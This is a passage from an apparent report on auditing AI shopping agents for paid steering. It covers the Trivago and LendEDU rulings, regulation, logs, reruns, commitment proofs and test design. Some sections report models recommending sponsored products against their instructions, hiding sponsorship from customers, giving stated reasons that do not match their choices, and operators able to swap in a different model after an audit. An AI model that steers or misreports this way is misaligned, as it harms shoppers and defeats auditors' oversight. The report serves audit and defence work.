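Auditors would also have to examine Amazon's sponsored prompts, which are paid suggestions for what to ask. Unlike an advertisement below an answer, a sponsored prompt can change the conversation, and the experiment with GPT-6 Sol showed that a slanted question can lead to a worse recommendation. An auditor could click the sponsored prompt in some trials and type a neutral question about the same kind of product in others, then compare the products the assistant recommends and the drawbacks it mentions.

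## What company records reveal and who can demand them

Someone testing ChatGPT or Alexa for Shopping from the outside can record which product comes first, but usually can't see what the operator would have earned on the others. Regulators and courts can sometimes get that information. Two cases against older comparison websites show what it can be used to prove.

### How Trivago chose its top offer

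Trivago compares the prices that different booking sites charge for the same hotel. Its Australian television advertisements promised "the ideal hotel for the best price". The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Trivago in August 2018. In January 2020 a Federal Court of Australia judge found that Trivago had misled consumers. The judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), explains how the ranking worked.

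Booking sites paid Trivago for every click on their offers, whether or not the user booked. Each site chose how much to bid per click. Trivago hid offers with bids below a minimum, then highlighted one offer for each hotel in large green type. Three others appeared beside it in smaller type, and users had to press "More Deals" to see the rest.

Trivago's algorithm chose which offer to highlight by scoring every offer, mainly on the room price and the site's bid. Trivago first multiplied each bid by a "priority modifier". It also estimated its "gain" from showing an offer by multiplying the adjusted bid by the chance that a user would click. If a site bid $2, the modifier was 1.1 and the chance of a click was 10%, the adjusted bid would be $2.20 and the gain 22 cents. Trivago left out offers with too little gain, so a site with the cheapest room could lose the highlighted spot, or disappear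 from the page, if it bid too little.

### Two experts with the same data

The ACCC and Trivago each hired a computer scientist, Mr Bajanov and Professor Parkes. Both had descriptions of the algorithm and Trivago's data for four cities on three dates between December 2017 and April 2018. They agreed on most of the facts but reached very different answers about what mattered most in choosing the top offer:

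| | Bajanov's method | Parkes's method |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the bid per click | 52.9% to 59.2% | 33.8% to 44.8% |
| Importance of the room price | 0.7% to 1.0% | 45.5% to 60.0% |

Bajanov trained a statistical model to predict which offers had won. Parkes changed the prices and bids and worked out which offers would then win. An invented listing shows how both could be right. Suppose the score is ten times the bid minus the room price:

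| Booking site | Room price | Bid per click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $1 | −190 |
| B | $201 | $2 | −181 |
| C | $260 | $3 | −230 |

B wins. C pays Trivago the most but is too expensive to compete. A and B cost almost the same, so the bid decides between them. If most competitive offers have similar prices, the bid will best predict which one wins, as Bajanov found. But price also matters a great deal, since A would win if B charged $211.

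The judge didn't choose between the methods, because they were used to answer different questions. He said that even by Parkes's figures, the bid was a very significant factor.

The same dispute could arise in an audit of an AI agent. Suppose the records show that commissions predict an agent's first choice much better than prices do. The operator could reply that the agent had already ruled out overpriced products. To measure steering, the auditor needs to change the commission alone, as Parkes's method allows. How often commissions decided the outcome in practice is also worth reporting. An operator that hires its own auditor shouldn't be free to report only the figure that looks better.

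### What the 66.8% means

The experts agreed that Trivago gave the top position to a more expensive offer in 66.8% of listings. The figure is correct, but it counts cheaper offers that Trivago had filtered out and users never saw, so the share of listings that also displayed a cheaper offer is probably lower. The 66.8% figure may still be more useful for a traveller who wanted the cheapest room, since the hidden offers were real.

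The price difference was usually small:

| Price of the highlighted offer | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Same as the cheapest | 33.2% |
| Within 1% of the cheapest | 63.1% |
| Within 5% | 79.3% |
| Within 10% | 88.7% |
| Within 20% | 97.3% |

In nearly half of the listings with a more expensive top offer, the traveller would have lost at most $2 on a $200 room. In about 11% of all listings, the price gap was more than 10%.

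When the top offer wasn't the cheapest, it paid Trivago more per click than the cheapest one in 95.9% of cases. Parkes pointed out that this almost had to be true, because the score depended mainly on price and bid, so an offer with a worse price needed a better bid to win. In 84.5% of listings, the top offer was cheaper than average and paid more than average. The records therefore show that the algorithm usually found a fairly cheap room but often passed over the cheapest one for one that paid Trivago more. They don't support the idea that Trivago simply sold the top position to whoever paid most.

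### Were the dearer rooms better?

Trivago's advertisements promised the best price, but its expert, Parkes, also argued that the top offer could be a better deal than a cheaper one. In July and August 2019, he examined 85 listings in which the top offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. He compared the two offers on features such as breakfast, Wi-Fi and free cancellation. Their features differed in 87% of the listings, and the statistically significant differences favoured the top offer.

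Yet both experts agreed that the algorithm didn't use these features. Parkes suggested that they influenced it indirectly, because booking sites might bid more for offers that people were likely to book, so a high bid would be a sign of quality. The judge wasn't persuaded, because neither expert could see how the sites set their bids. Parkes also hadn't estimated what the extra features were worth, or compared the top offer with the offers that Trivago had hidden.

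An operator could defend ranking headphones D first by saying that they have better sound. An auditor without access to the ranking system would have to argue about whether the sound is better and how much the shopper cares about it. If the auditor can inspect the system, they may find that it never received any information about sound. D could still be a good choice, but the operator couldn't then claim to have recommended it for its sound.

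### The cost to travellers

The Federal Court of Australia's penalty decision, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), reports that Australian users clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times between December 2016 and September 2019, and that 93% of those clicks were on the top offer. About 57 million clicks went to a top offer that wasn't the cheapest. Trivago earned A$53 million to A$58 million more from these clicks than it would have if the users had chosen the cheapest offers.

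Travellers overpaid by an estimated A$37 million, or about A$30 million after allowing for cancelled bookings. On average, about 3% of the clicks that Trivago could track led to a booking. If that rate applied to all clicks, travellers overpaid by an average of a little over A$20 per affected booking, a loss few people would discover.

In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, a customer could lose $750 while the site gained only $13.50 at a 1% commission. Trivago's extra revenue, by contrast, was larger than the travellers' loss, because booking sites paid for every click and most clicks didn't lead to a booking. We therefore can't estimate the harm to shoppers from an operator's earnings alone.

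The ACCC asked for a penalty of at least A$90 million, and Trivago proposed no more than A$15 million. The judge set it at A$44.7 million, more than the travellers' estimated loss but less than Trivago's extra revenue. He found no evidence that Trivago had compensated anyone. The ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* describes the A$58 million as the fees from clicks on offers that weren't the cheapest. The judgment puts those fees at about A$92 million and gives A$58 million as the higher estimate of the extra revenue.

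Even Trivago's own records didn't show exactly which clicks had led to bookings or which room types and extras each offer included, so the A$30 million is an estimate that relies on several assumptions. An agent that handles the payment itself, as ChatGPT Wallet does, should give its operator better records of what people bought and how much they paid.

The records also showed more about what the algorithm did than about what anyone at Trivago was thinking. The judge found that Trivago had designed the algorithm deliberately, but he couldn't reach a conclusion about senior managers' involvement.

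### LendEDU's sold rankings

In a 2020 US case, the evidence came from emails and a contract. LendEDU, a website that ranked student loans and other financial products, called its rankings "objective" and "unbiased". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that lenders could pay for better rankings. According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), payment affected companies' numerical rankings, star ratings and places in tables of interest rates, and LendEDU added or removed companies depending on payment.

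deBanked's *Lender Ranking Website Accused By FTC Of Misleading Rankings* reports emails in which LendEDU's chief executive and a vice president discussed with a company how much it would pay per click to be first on the list of student loan refinancing companies. A contract promised that company, or possibly another, a place "[n]o lower than position three". LendEDU had earlier said that payment didn't influence its ratings.

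LendEDU settled for $350,000, so no court tested the allegations. The order bans it from misrepresenting how objective its rankings are and requires it to disclose the influence of payments. So that the FTC can check whether the company has changed, it must also keep records of its compliance and supply further reports within ten business days if the agency asks in writing. These duties last twenty years, with some exceptions.

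### What outside tests would have missed

Anyone could have pressed "More Deals" on Trivago and found a cheaper room. Repeating this for thousands of hotels would have shown that the top offer often wasn't the cheapest. But outsiders couldn't have seen the bids, so they might have thought it just as likely that Trivago preferred reliable booking sites. Their sample would also have missed the hidden offers.

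A tester also wouldn't have known how people used the page. In January 2018, before suing Trivago, the ACCC asked the company for information. Trivago's reply covered about 13 months, and the Federal Court of Australia accepted part of it as evidence. Users clicked on a highlighted offer in about 20 million sessions, and on a deal from the fuller list in only 1.4 million. So most people who clicked didn't use the fuller list, where the cheaper offers were available.

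In LendEDU's case, a tester might have noticed that one lender kept its high position while others moved. LendEDU could have replied that its editors liked that lender, but an email setting a price for first place would be much harder to explain innocently.

A contract proves that a company agreed to sell a position, but doesn't show how much worse off its users were. Trivago's data made it possible to estimate that harm, and because its algorithm was a formula with known inputs, the experts could recalculate the score of any offer. A language model doesn't rank products with such a formula, so even an auditor with full access would have to run it many times.

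### What the EU requires of ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on the responsibilities of online services, puts extra duties on the largest ones. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group by classing it as a "very large online search engine". *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that it is the first AI chatbot to come under the act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI declared 159.1 million (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

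OpenAI must comply within four months of being notified, or "by January 2027" according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must then assess and reduce the "systemic risks" its service creates. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that these include risks to online shoppers. OpenAI must also submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data.

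These duties could produce the evidence that outside testers lack, but they don't guarantee it. The audits check whether a company is meeting its obligations under the act. An auditor could conclude that OpenAI had properly assessed the risk of biased recommendations without rerunning any shopping requests. Researchers have to apply for internal data through a national regulator and show that they need it to study a systemic risk in the EU. A company can object that the data contain trade secrets, and it might try to protect the details of its commissions or system prompts first.

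The act's strictest duties also depend on size. A developer who builds a shopping agent on Shopify's catalogue and attracts 50,000 users won't face them, although a developer that small may rely more on commissions than OpenAI does.

Another EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, covers what shoppers must be told. It bans search results that don't clearly disclose payment for a higher ranking. Websites that let people search the products of several sellers must also explain the main criteria behind their rankings, although search engines have separate rules. It's unclear whether a chatbot's written recommendation counts as a search result. The Commission's decision to call ChatGPT a search engine makes it easier to argue that it does, but the Commission made that decision under a different law.

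### What regulators expect in the UK and US

In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) confirmed that existing consumer law applies to the AI agents that businesses use. *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, by Downes for the consumer organisation Which?, explains that an agent that compares deals must give accurate results and disclose how it ranks them and any links with suppliers. A retailer is responsible for its agent even if another company built it, and can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It is less clear who is responsible when a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini misrepresents a product.

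The CMA and three other UK regulators followed this with a joint statement in late 2026. According to Lewis Silkin, the regulators told businesses to think about how they disclose any commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations. The regulators also said that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

Trivago's case suggests that a general disclosure may not be enough. From April 2019, its website displayed the words "How payments to us affect ranking" beside an information button. The Federal Court of Australia still found that the website misled people until at least September 2019. A traveller can't tell from such a notice whether the site has passed over a cheaper room at the hotel she is looking at.

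In the US, the FTC can use the general ban on deceptive business practices, as it did against LendEDU. An operator that called its agent unbiased but sold the top recommendation would be an obvious target. An operator that merely kept quiet about such payments might be one too, since the LendEDU complaint had a separate count for failing to disclose them, as FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter pointed out in her statement on the case. But no rule specifically requires an AI agent to disclose its conflicts of interest, as Stanford HAI noted, so the FTC would have to argue each case under the general ban.

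The FTC and the ACCC can also demand documents during an investigation. Independent researchers in the UK and US mostly depend on an operator's cooperation, or on records that become public through a court case. Court cases can take years. The ACCC's case covered conduct from December 2016, and the penalty came in April 2022. An AI operator could replace its model many times in five years, and investigators could examine the old versions only if the operator had kept them.

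### What a useful log contains

Some respondents to the UK regulators called for traceable logs of what agents do, and Lewis Silkin advises businesses to record their agents' actions and permissions in case a customer disputes a purchase. Such a log might show that the agent bought headphones B for $140 with the user's approval. That would settle whether the user agreed to the purchase, but not whether the agent should have ranked B first.

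To check the ranking, an auditor needs to know which other products the agent considered and what it knew about them. A complete record would include:

- the conversation and any stored memories that the agent used
- every product it retrieved, in the order the model received them, with the prices and ratings at that moment
- products that the operator's software removed before the model saw the list
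- the system prompt, the model version and its settings
- what the operator would have earned on each product

Records of removed products matter because of cases like Trivago's. If a log lists only the products the model received, it won't include a cheaper pair of headphones that the operator filtered out because the seller paid no commission.

Logs like these contain a lot of personal information, because shopping requests can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or money trouble. To protect shoppers' privacy, the auditor could work on the operator's computers and take away only the totals, but this would give the operator more control over the audit.

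The operator could also withhold embarrassing records. An auditor can make this harder by choosing the sample at random and comparing it with other records. For instance, if the accounts show commission on 10,000 sales last month, the logs should contain a recommendation for nearly all of them.

### Rerunning real requests

With full logs, an auditor can restore the conversation, product data and model version from the day of a real shopping request. The auditor can then rerun the request many times, both with the original commissions and sponsorships and with the operator's software set to act as if nobody had paid.

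The change has to come before the agent asks any questions and before the software assembles the product list, since payment can influence both.

Suppose an auditor reruns 1,000 real requests for headphones. The highest-paying pair comes first 300 times with the payments in place and 240 times without them. The difference is six percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points if each run is independent. The auditor can then examine the requests in which the winner changed and estimate how much the change cost those shoppers. Real requests have a big advantage over invented test questions because they reflect what people ask for and how often.

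The auditor should rerun each version several times to allow for chance. Rerun conversations may also stop making sense. If the agent originally asked about battery life and now asks about comfort, the log contains no answer to the new question. The auditor could rerun only the part after the user's last message, but would then miss any steering through the agent's choice of questions. The auditor could instead invent the user's answer, which would keep the new question in the test but make the results less realistic.

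If the operator has trained the model to favour a partner, removing current payments won't change that preference, so the test would find little commercial influence even though the partner had benefited from the training.

### Reading prompts and comparing versions

Reading the system prompt and the commission table takes much less time. An instruction to put partner brands first would be strong evidence that the operator intended to steer shoppers, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't steer them. GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight even when the prompt told it to serve only the customer.

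An auditor can use the commission table to decide which requests to examine. If the operator earns 12% on one brand of headphones and 2% on its closest rival, the auditor should concentrate on requests for which both are reasonable choices. The table should also list other benefits the operator receives, such as discounted data or a share in a seller's business.

Auditors shouldn't rely on what a company calls the numbers in its system. Parkes described Trivago's priority modifier as a kind of quality adjustment. The modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score", which Trivago had told booking sites was a measure of their pages' quality for users. But neither expert could analyse how Trivago calculated the score, and no Trivago employee gave evidence about it at trial, so the judge refused to accept that the score worked as described.

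Comparing model versions can reveal steering that a rerun without payments would miss. The auditor gives the same requests and products to the versions from before and after an update. If products with high commissions rank higher after the update while similar products with low commissions don't, the operator should explain why. The change could still be accidental, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's preferences for particular lamps and toilet paper changed when Google replaced a preview version.

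Internal documents may help show whether a company biased its rankings by accident or on purpose. Companies often run A/B tests, in which they try a change on some users first and compare the results with those of other users. Trivago's chief data officer told the Federal Court of Australia that the company now discusses planned tests and changes to its algorithm at monthly compliance meetings. If an AI operator kept similar records, an auditor could see whether it had approved an update because users got better recommendations or because revenue rose.

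### The agent's own reasons

An operator might offer the agent's explanations as evidence that its rankings are honest, but an explanation can be factually true without being the real reason for a ranking. If the agent says it chose headphones B for their battery life, B may really have the longest battery life and still have been chosen for another reason. On Trivago, a highlighted hotel offer might well have included breakfast when the cheapest one didn't, but breakfast couldn't have been the reason it was highlighted, because the algorithm had no information about breakfast.

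Language models also give reasons that poorly match their choices. In the 2025 ACES tests, some models explained missing a 1% discount by saying it was probably a display error. In the 2026 flight experiment, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not say it was sponsored, so the customer would not have learned about an instruction that may have caused the recommendation.

The private reasoning that some models write before they answer can be more revealing. Maier and colleagues' 2026 replication of the flight experiment suggests that this reasoning often mentions sponsors that the reply to the customer leaves out. An auditor with access to the reasoning could use these mentions as evidence of steering. But the absence of a sponsor from the reasoning doesn't prove that the agent ranked products honestly, because the sponsor's payment may have affected the list of products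 or the model's training.

Testing an agent's stated reason is better than judging whether it sounds sincere. If the agent's stated reason for preferring product B to product A is battery life, the auditor can change B's battery life to match A's and run the request again. If B still wins just as often, battery life didn't decide the ranking. The auditor can then remove B's commission and check whether that changes how often B wins.

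### Proof that a particular model ran

An operator could let auditors test an honest model and then give the public a different one. This can be detected with cryptography. The operator publishes a short code computed from all the numbers that make up the model, and changing any of those numbers would change the code. With each answer, the operator also supplies a mathematical proof that the model matching the code produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof, and the operator can keep the model secret.

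Such a proof would expose some kinds of steering. If an operator secretly boosted the neurons associated with a hotel chain, as in the auction proposed by Yun and colleagues, the calculations of the model it ran would no longer match those of the published model. But the proof would still be valid if the operator had included the boost in the program it committed to.

The proof also doesn't show whether the ranking is good. Suppose an agent's model strongly tends to recommend whichever product is listed first. The operator puts B first because B's seller pays, and removes A, which is cheaper and better. The model then recommends B, and a proof would correctly confirm that the approved model recommended B from the list it received.

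An operator could commit to its system prompt in the same way and prove that it used the same prompt for everyone. It could also commit to the software that retrieves and orders the products. Each commitment would make it harder to hide a payment's influence on the rankings, but a biased system could still pass these checks. Someone still has to test the committed version to find out how it ranks products, and the proof can then show that shoppers are getting that version.

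## How to design an audit of a comparison agent

Outsiders can test an agent without seeing its logs or system prompt. They need a written description of what a shopper wants, products whose merits they know, and enough repeated requests to tell a pattern from chance.

### Fix the preferences first

Before sending any requests, the auditor should write a brief describing what the shopper wants. For headphones, the auditor might write that the shopper will pay at most $150 including delivery, values an hour of battery life at $4 and cares about nothing else. An auditor who chose the value of an hour after seeing the answers could make the same agent look good or bad. Publishing the brief and the planned analysis in advance prevents this.

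Some requests should contain the shopper's whole brief, and others only a short line such as "good headphones under $150". If the agent asks a question, the tester answers from the brief. An agent that does well with the full requests and badly with the short ones can compare products but doesn't find out what the shopper needs.

The value of an hour doesn't matter if one product is best at everything the shopper mentions. In every *CAVEAT* task, exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every preference, so any other purchase is a mistake. These tasks are easy to score, but they leave out close calls, where subtle steering is most likely, so an audit needs both kinds of task.

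### Choose the products

The four headphones from the earlier example would make a good test set, because C and D are dominated, while the choice between A and B depends on the shopper's priorities.

An auditor can paste four invented headphone listings into the chat and ask the agent which pair to buy. If the listings differ only in price and battery life, the operator can't defend the agent's choice by saying that pair sounds better. However, this doesn't test the agent's own search. Asking the agent to find headphones itself does, but the auditor then has to check prices and stock in several shops at about the same time to know what the agent could have found.

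An audit also needs a control, to show whether the agent can find the best product when nobody is trying to steer it. *CAVEAT* ran each task in two versions of a mock shop with the same products and prices. One version used sponsored slots, promotions, late fees and other tactics to favour certain products. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts in the plain shop and 17.3% in the shop with these tactics. In a harder test with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol on a high reasoning setting fell from 90% to zero in 50 attempts. Without the plain shop, the agent might have seemed unable to handle so many products.

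An outsider can't switch off a real shop's tactics, but they can paste the same products into the chat as a plain list and compare the results.

The auditor should record the full price at the checkout. In one *CAVEAT* test, the search results showed the price of a basic version, but the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's page. GPT-5.6 Terra, on a low reasoning setting, bought the misleadingly priced product in 35 of 60 attempts. An auditor who copied prices from the search results might score those purchases as correct.

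### Score each answer

The auditor can score six kinds of failure:

- Constraint violations, such as recommending a $180 pair to someone with a $150 limit.
- Dominated picks, such as D.
- Regret, in dollars.
- Factual errors, such as a battery life that differs from the manufacturer's figure.
- Omissions, such as leaving out a cheaper pair or a delivery charge.
- Missing disclosure, when a seller pays and the answer doesn't say so.

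Missing disclosure is hardest for an outside auditor to score, because they must first know that a payment exists. Affiliate links and published partner programmes reveal only some payments.

Calculating regret is simple once the brief gives a value for an hour:

| Headphones | Value of battery life at $4 an hour | Price | Net value | Regret if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 | $90 | $30 | $10 |
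| B | $160 | $120 | $40 | $0 |
| C | $152 | $140 | $12 | $28 |
| D | $112 | $100 | $12 | $28 |

The net values leave out whatever the four pairs have in common, which doesn't affect the regret. Suppose an agent chooses B in 70% of trials, A in 20% and D in 10%. Its average regret is

0.7 × $0 + 0.2 × $10 + 0.1 × $28 = $4.80

More than half of this regret comes from the one trial in ten in which the agent chose D. An agent that chose B 52% of the time and A 48% of the time would also have an average regret of $4.80, without ever choosing a dominated option such as D. That agent may only have misjudged how much the shopper values battery life, but choosing D is wrong however much the shopper values an hour of it. An auditor should therefore report dominated picks separately from regret.

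### Change one thing at a time

These scores show how good the recommendations are, but not what caused them. Swap tests can help with that.

For an order swap, the tester sends the same four listings in different orders. For a brand swap, the tester exchanges the names on A and B and changes nothing else. A real brand can be a reasonable clue to reliability, so this test is fairest when the brief says the shopper doesn't care about brands. For a profile swap, the tester changes the shopper's job or neighbourhood but not her budget or priorities. This swap is worth testing because most models in the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues recommended the expensive flight more often to richer customers.

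Sponsor swaps are much harder to do from outside. An auditor can write "Sponsored" beside a pasted listing, but this only measures how the agent reacts to the label. To change who pays, the auditor needs help from the operator or from a seller willing to turn its advertising on and off on randomly chosen days.

The order in which a request lists preferences can matter too. *CAVEAT* asked GPT-5.6 Sol for products that were best in two ways, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, and varied which preference came first without giving either priority. The agent never found the best product in this test. When preference A came first, it bought the product that was best on A, out of those it had inspected, in 45 of 50 attempts. When B came first, it bought the best on B in 41 of 50. An auditor who always mentioned battery life first could mistake this order effect for a preference for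 the brand with the longest-lasting battery, so auditors need to shuffle the order of preferences as well.

An audit can easily change too much at once. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tested whether commissions affect the messages of a simulated travel agent. In one version, a language model was told to maximise the platform's commission and wrote a recommendation. In the other, the traveller saw only a template with the price, the commission rate and any extras. A second language model played the traveller and rated how well the trip seemed to fit, among other things, and a formula turned these ratings into a decision to accept or refuse. With one model as the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points, but the two versions differed in more than the instruction to maximise commission.

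But a recommendation that the model wrote to help the traveller might also have been more persuasive than a bare template. To isolate the effect of telling the model to maximise commission, the tester would have to compare two messages by the same model, one written with that instruction and one without. Liu also cautions that the simulation isn't direct evidence about real customers.

### When the agent always picks the same product

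Selection rates can hide large differences when they are close to 100%. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, GPT-4o chose between two matched products, one with an extra sentence. At equal prices, it almost always chose that product, whether the sentence was a neutral fact or a claim to be a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. The researchers then raised the product's price in steps until GPT-4o chose it only half the time. The neutral sentence offset a price increase of about 2%, and the best-seller claim about 13%, or $17 on a $130 product.

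An auditor could measure a payment's effect in the same way, by finding how much more the sponsored pair can cost before the agent stops favouring it. This gives a dollar figure that shoppers and regulators can understand, but it isn't very precise. Rephrasing the question changed some results by about eight percentage points. An agent that hardly reacts to price will also produce a very large figure for almost any influence. Amazon's Nova Micro, for example, kept choosing products with the strongest sales claims even at more than double the price. The auditor therefore also needs trials in which only the price differs.

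### How many requests to send

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a payment raises B's selection rate. The number of trials needed in each arm, meaning with and without the payment, is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the selection rates in the two arms. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power. The test then has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the payment has no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

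| Change in selection rate | Trials needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 25% to 35% | About 330 |
| 25% to 30% | About 1,250 |
| 25% to 27% | About 7,550 |
| 25% to 26% | About 29,800 |

A small amount of steering is hard to detect because chance alone moves the rates by a few points. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes roughly 23 times as many requests. Detecting a rise from 25% to 27% takes about 15,100 requests in total, more than eight times as many as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent in their audit.

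A small effect can still matter when an operator has many users. If a payment changes the winner in 2% of a million requests, it affects 20,000 shoppers. If each loses $10, the total loss is $200,000.

The formula also assumes that every trial adds independent evidence, which isn't true if the auditor keeps asking about the same few products. *A Cue's Hidden Price* is based on 113,472 trials but only six pairs of products in each of two categories. The best-seller claim on headphones could offset a price increase of anywhere from 10% to more than 26%, depending on the pair. An auditor would learn little about the other pairs from a thousand more trials with one pair, so testing 100 sets of products five times each is better than testing five sets 100 times each.

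Matching the trials can reduce the number needed. The auditor sends each request in both versions and counts only the requests in which the decision changed. If the payment has no effect, a change in either direction is equally likely. In a second test by Liu, with a different model as the traveller, the decision changed in five of 143 pairs, always towards accepting. Five changes are too few to reach the 5% significance level, because the chance of all five going the same way by luck is 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 6.25%.

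Liu then enlarged the sample to 270 pairs. Eight decisions changed, all towards accepting, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This makes a real effect more likely, but auditors who collect more data whenever they narrowly miss the significance threshold will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. An auditor should set the sample size in advance, or plan from the start when to check the results and adjust the threshold to account for those checks.

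### Correcting for many comparisons

If an auditor runs 20 independent swap tests on an unbiased agent, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. An auditor who reported only the most striking result would often accuse an innocent operator.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each is 0.25%, and detecting a rise from 25% to 35% takes about 620 trials in each arm instead of 330.

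A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) used it to keep that share to 5% across 63 tests. This method is suitable for deciding what to investigate further. Before publicly accusing an operator, the auditor should repeat the suspicious tests with fresh requests or use the stricter correction.

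### Test accounts and real users

The auditor should send requests through the consumer interface, because the API may use different sources, different instructions or a different model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh browser profile for each chatbot request, without logging in, and sent it through a home internet connection in the Netherlands. They shuffled the questions before each round and typically left about two hours between repeats. These steps prevented earlier questions from influencing later ones and kept the location constant.

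An audit needs to repeat each question, even for yes-or-no measures. When the researchers asked the same question three times, whether the answer called any product "the best" changed in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the service, so a screenshot of one answer is weak evidence of how an assistant usually behaves.

To find out what regular customers see, an auditor can create accounts with invented histories, as Lurie and colleagues did for ChatGPT's advertisements. The auditor can then run swap tests on pairs of accounts that differ in just one feature. But a few weeks of scripted purchases may not resemble the history a real customer builds up over years.

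Volunteers can instead donate their conversations, which show what people ask and what the agent tells them. But volunteers may be unusual shoppers, their chats may contain private information, and the auditor can't see what the agent would have said if a different seller had paid. The conversations also rarely include enough about the shopper's preferences to calculate regret.

The auditor could combine the two by giving volunteers requests to send from their own accounts. The volunteers would state their preferences beforehand, and a program would randomly choose which version of a request each one sends. This keeps the real histories and still allows a comparison, but it needs more people because the volunteers' histories add variation.

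### Errors by AI judges

A small team can't read thousands of answers. Ordinary software can check whether a recommended product exceeds the budget or is dominated by another option, meaning it is no better in any respect and worse in at least one. Software that checks whether an answer left out something important is much harder to write, so auditors often use a language model as a judge.

A judge's mistakes can distort the results badly. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the answers that fail to disclose a sponsor but also wrongly flags 10% of those that do disclose one. If 20% of answers lack disclosure, the judge will flag 26%. It will still flag 10% if every answer discloses its sponsor.

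In a swap test, these errors make a real difference look smaller. A rise from 20% to 30% would appear as a rise from 26% to 34%. If the judge makes the same errors in both arms, it won't create a difference where none exists. To help keep the errors the same, the auditor should hide from the judge which arm each answer came from.

An audit is also more likely to catch slanted questions if the judge is told to assess the agent's questions as well as its final answer. The judge in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* approved every recommendation that followed a slanted question. But when asked whether the conversation covered the important trade-off between the products, the same judge said no in all 20 cases.

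People should check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it didn't flag. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues built their collection of shopping questions by using a language model to find them among ordinary chats. Human annotators confirmed 89% of the questions they checked, but nobody checked the chats the model had rejected, so the researchers couldn't tell how many shopping questions it had missed. An audit that checks only flagged answers could likewise miss most of the steering.

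### Software that looks for advertisements

Other software looks for advertisements inside the text of an answer. Heineking and colleagues trained several detectors on answers into which language models had inserted advertisements. They then tested the detectors on new advertisements in different styles, to simulate advertisers trying to avoid detection.

The best detector found 99.8% of the advertisements in the original style and 98.9% of the subtle ones that newer models wrote, which gave factual reasons to buy. A much smaller detector that could run easily on a phone found 91.4% of the first kind but only 43.0% of the second.

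False alarms matter more when advertisements are rare. About 31% of the original test answers contained an advertisement. If only 100 of 10,000 real answers did, the error rates in the test imply that the best detector would find nearly all 100 and wrongly flag about 22 others. The small program would find about 91 and wrongly flag about 530, so most of its alarms would be false.

These figures are for artificial advertisements, and real ones may look different. Detecting a promotional sentence also doesn't prove that anyone paid for it, because models sometimes praise brands that haven't paid. And an agent can rank the sponsor's product first in neutral language, which leaves no advertisement to detect. Detectors are therefore more useful for choosing answers to examine than for proving steering.

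### People and AI auditing together

AI can also help people decide what to test. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping assistant, such as false specifications or ignored budgets. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI tools that suggested requests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half worked alone first.

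On average, 4.0% of a student's attempts exposed a failure without the tools, compared with 14.2% with them. The students also tried a wider variety of approaches with the tools. But 35 of the 71 students found no failures in either session, so an auditor shouldn't treat one person finding no problems as evidence that there are none.

The students relied heavily on the AI's judgment. The AI flagged a problem in 275 of 310 attempts, although only 51 attempts counted as successful, and some students complained that it exaggerated. Even so, students recorded the same type of failure as the AI in 96% of the flagged attempts, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

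These results suggest using AI freely to propose tests, but asking people to record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Using different models for the agent and the judge would also help, because a model may overlook mistakes that it would make itself. Park and colleagues used versions of Gemini 2.5 for both.

The study didn't involve commissions, so it doesn't show whether people and AI together are good at finding steering. Four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to know what the auditors had found, how much they had tested, and whether a successful test could be repeated after a fix. An auditor should therefore also keep the requests that revealed no problems.

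### If the preferences are incomplete

An operator can object that no real shopper says an hour of battery life is worth exactly $4. The auditor can answer by using a range. Suppose all we know is that an hour is worth between $2 and $5 to her. The regret for each pair then also has a range:

| Headphones | Lowest possible regret | Highest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $20 |
| B | $0 | $10 |
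| C | $26 | $34 |
| D | $14 | $40 |

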